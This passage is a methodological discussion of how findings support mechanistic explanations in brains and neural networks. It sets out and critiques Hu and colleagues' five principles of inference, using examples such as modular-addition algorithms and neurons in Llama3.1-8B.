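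The most general patterns are often the least useful for choosing between the remaining candidates. For example, every motion detector has to compare signals with different delays, so we can't use this pattern to identify which of the candidate mechanisms the mouse's retina uses. Levy's patterns and Craver's local explanations therefore have different uses. We can use a pattern to decide which candidates to consider, but we usually need findings from the system itself to choose between them.

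### Five principles of inference

Hu and colleagues (2026) give practical advice on getting from a finding to an explanation. They propose five principles for research on brains and artificial networks, and put a warning about measurement before them as number zero.

| Principle | What it asks researchers to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Ask how far the result depends on the method of measurement | Keeping extra connections during a test raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points |
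| 1 | Treat the choice of part as a hypothesis | Neurons grouped by frequency distinguished the Clock from the Pizza when single neurons could not |
| 2 | Distinguish information that is present from information that the system uses | Llama3.1-8B represents carries but hardly uses them in the way researchers tested |
| 3 | Distinguish whether a part matters from what it does | Silencing Nif disrupts a songbird's song, but the song returns after Nif is destroyed, so Nif probably doesn't supply its timing |
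| 4 | Distinguish what each part does from how the parts depend on one another | Each half of a mouse's brain can keep a planned movement and restore it in the other half |
| 5 | Look for what stays the same across systems, then reconsider the choice of part | Networks trained with different learning rules used different numbers of neurons for the same kind of computation |

Researchers need not follow these questions in order, and one study may address only some of them. Hu and colleagues expect researchers to revisit earlier questions in light of answers to later ones. For instance, if an algorithm stays the same while the neurons that carry it out change, a single neuron was probably the wrong part to study.

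The first principle includes a test at adjacent levels. Researchers who find a neuron that responds to one property should check whether the wider population still carries the information without that neuron. Those who find a pattern in a population should check whether a few neurons are enough to produce the behaviour.

The study of months in Llama3.1-8B similarly moved both down to single neurons and up to groups of them. Ablations showed that 28 neurons made most of one layer's contribution to addition. Grouping neurons by period then showed that the outputs within a group add up to an angle. Without the ablations, the explanation would have missed how few neurons matter, and the neurons would have looked like a collection of unrelated rules if they had only been studied one at a time.

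This is good advice, but a test at an adjacent level can still fail to distinguish the candidate explanations. For modular addition, the evidence from single neurons and from the network's output fitted both the Clock and the Pizza algorithms, so researchers had to look in between, at the step where the two differ. It seems better to work out where the candidates differ before choosing a level to examine. Hu and colleagues similarly ask researchers who study what a part does to derive predictions that would separate competing accounts.

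The principles also concentrate on what researchers find inside a system, and none of them covers what the training data or the environment already make unlikely. For transformers that track a hidden state, this evidence from outside the model counted against most of the sums that attention can compute.
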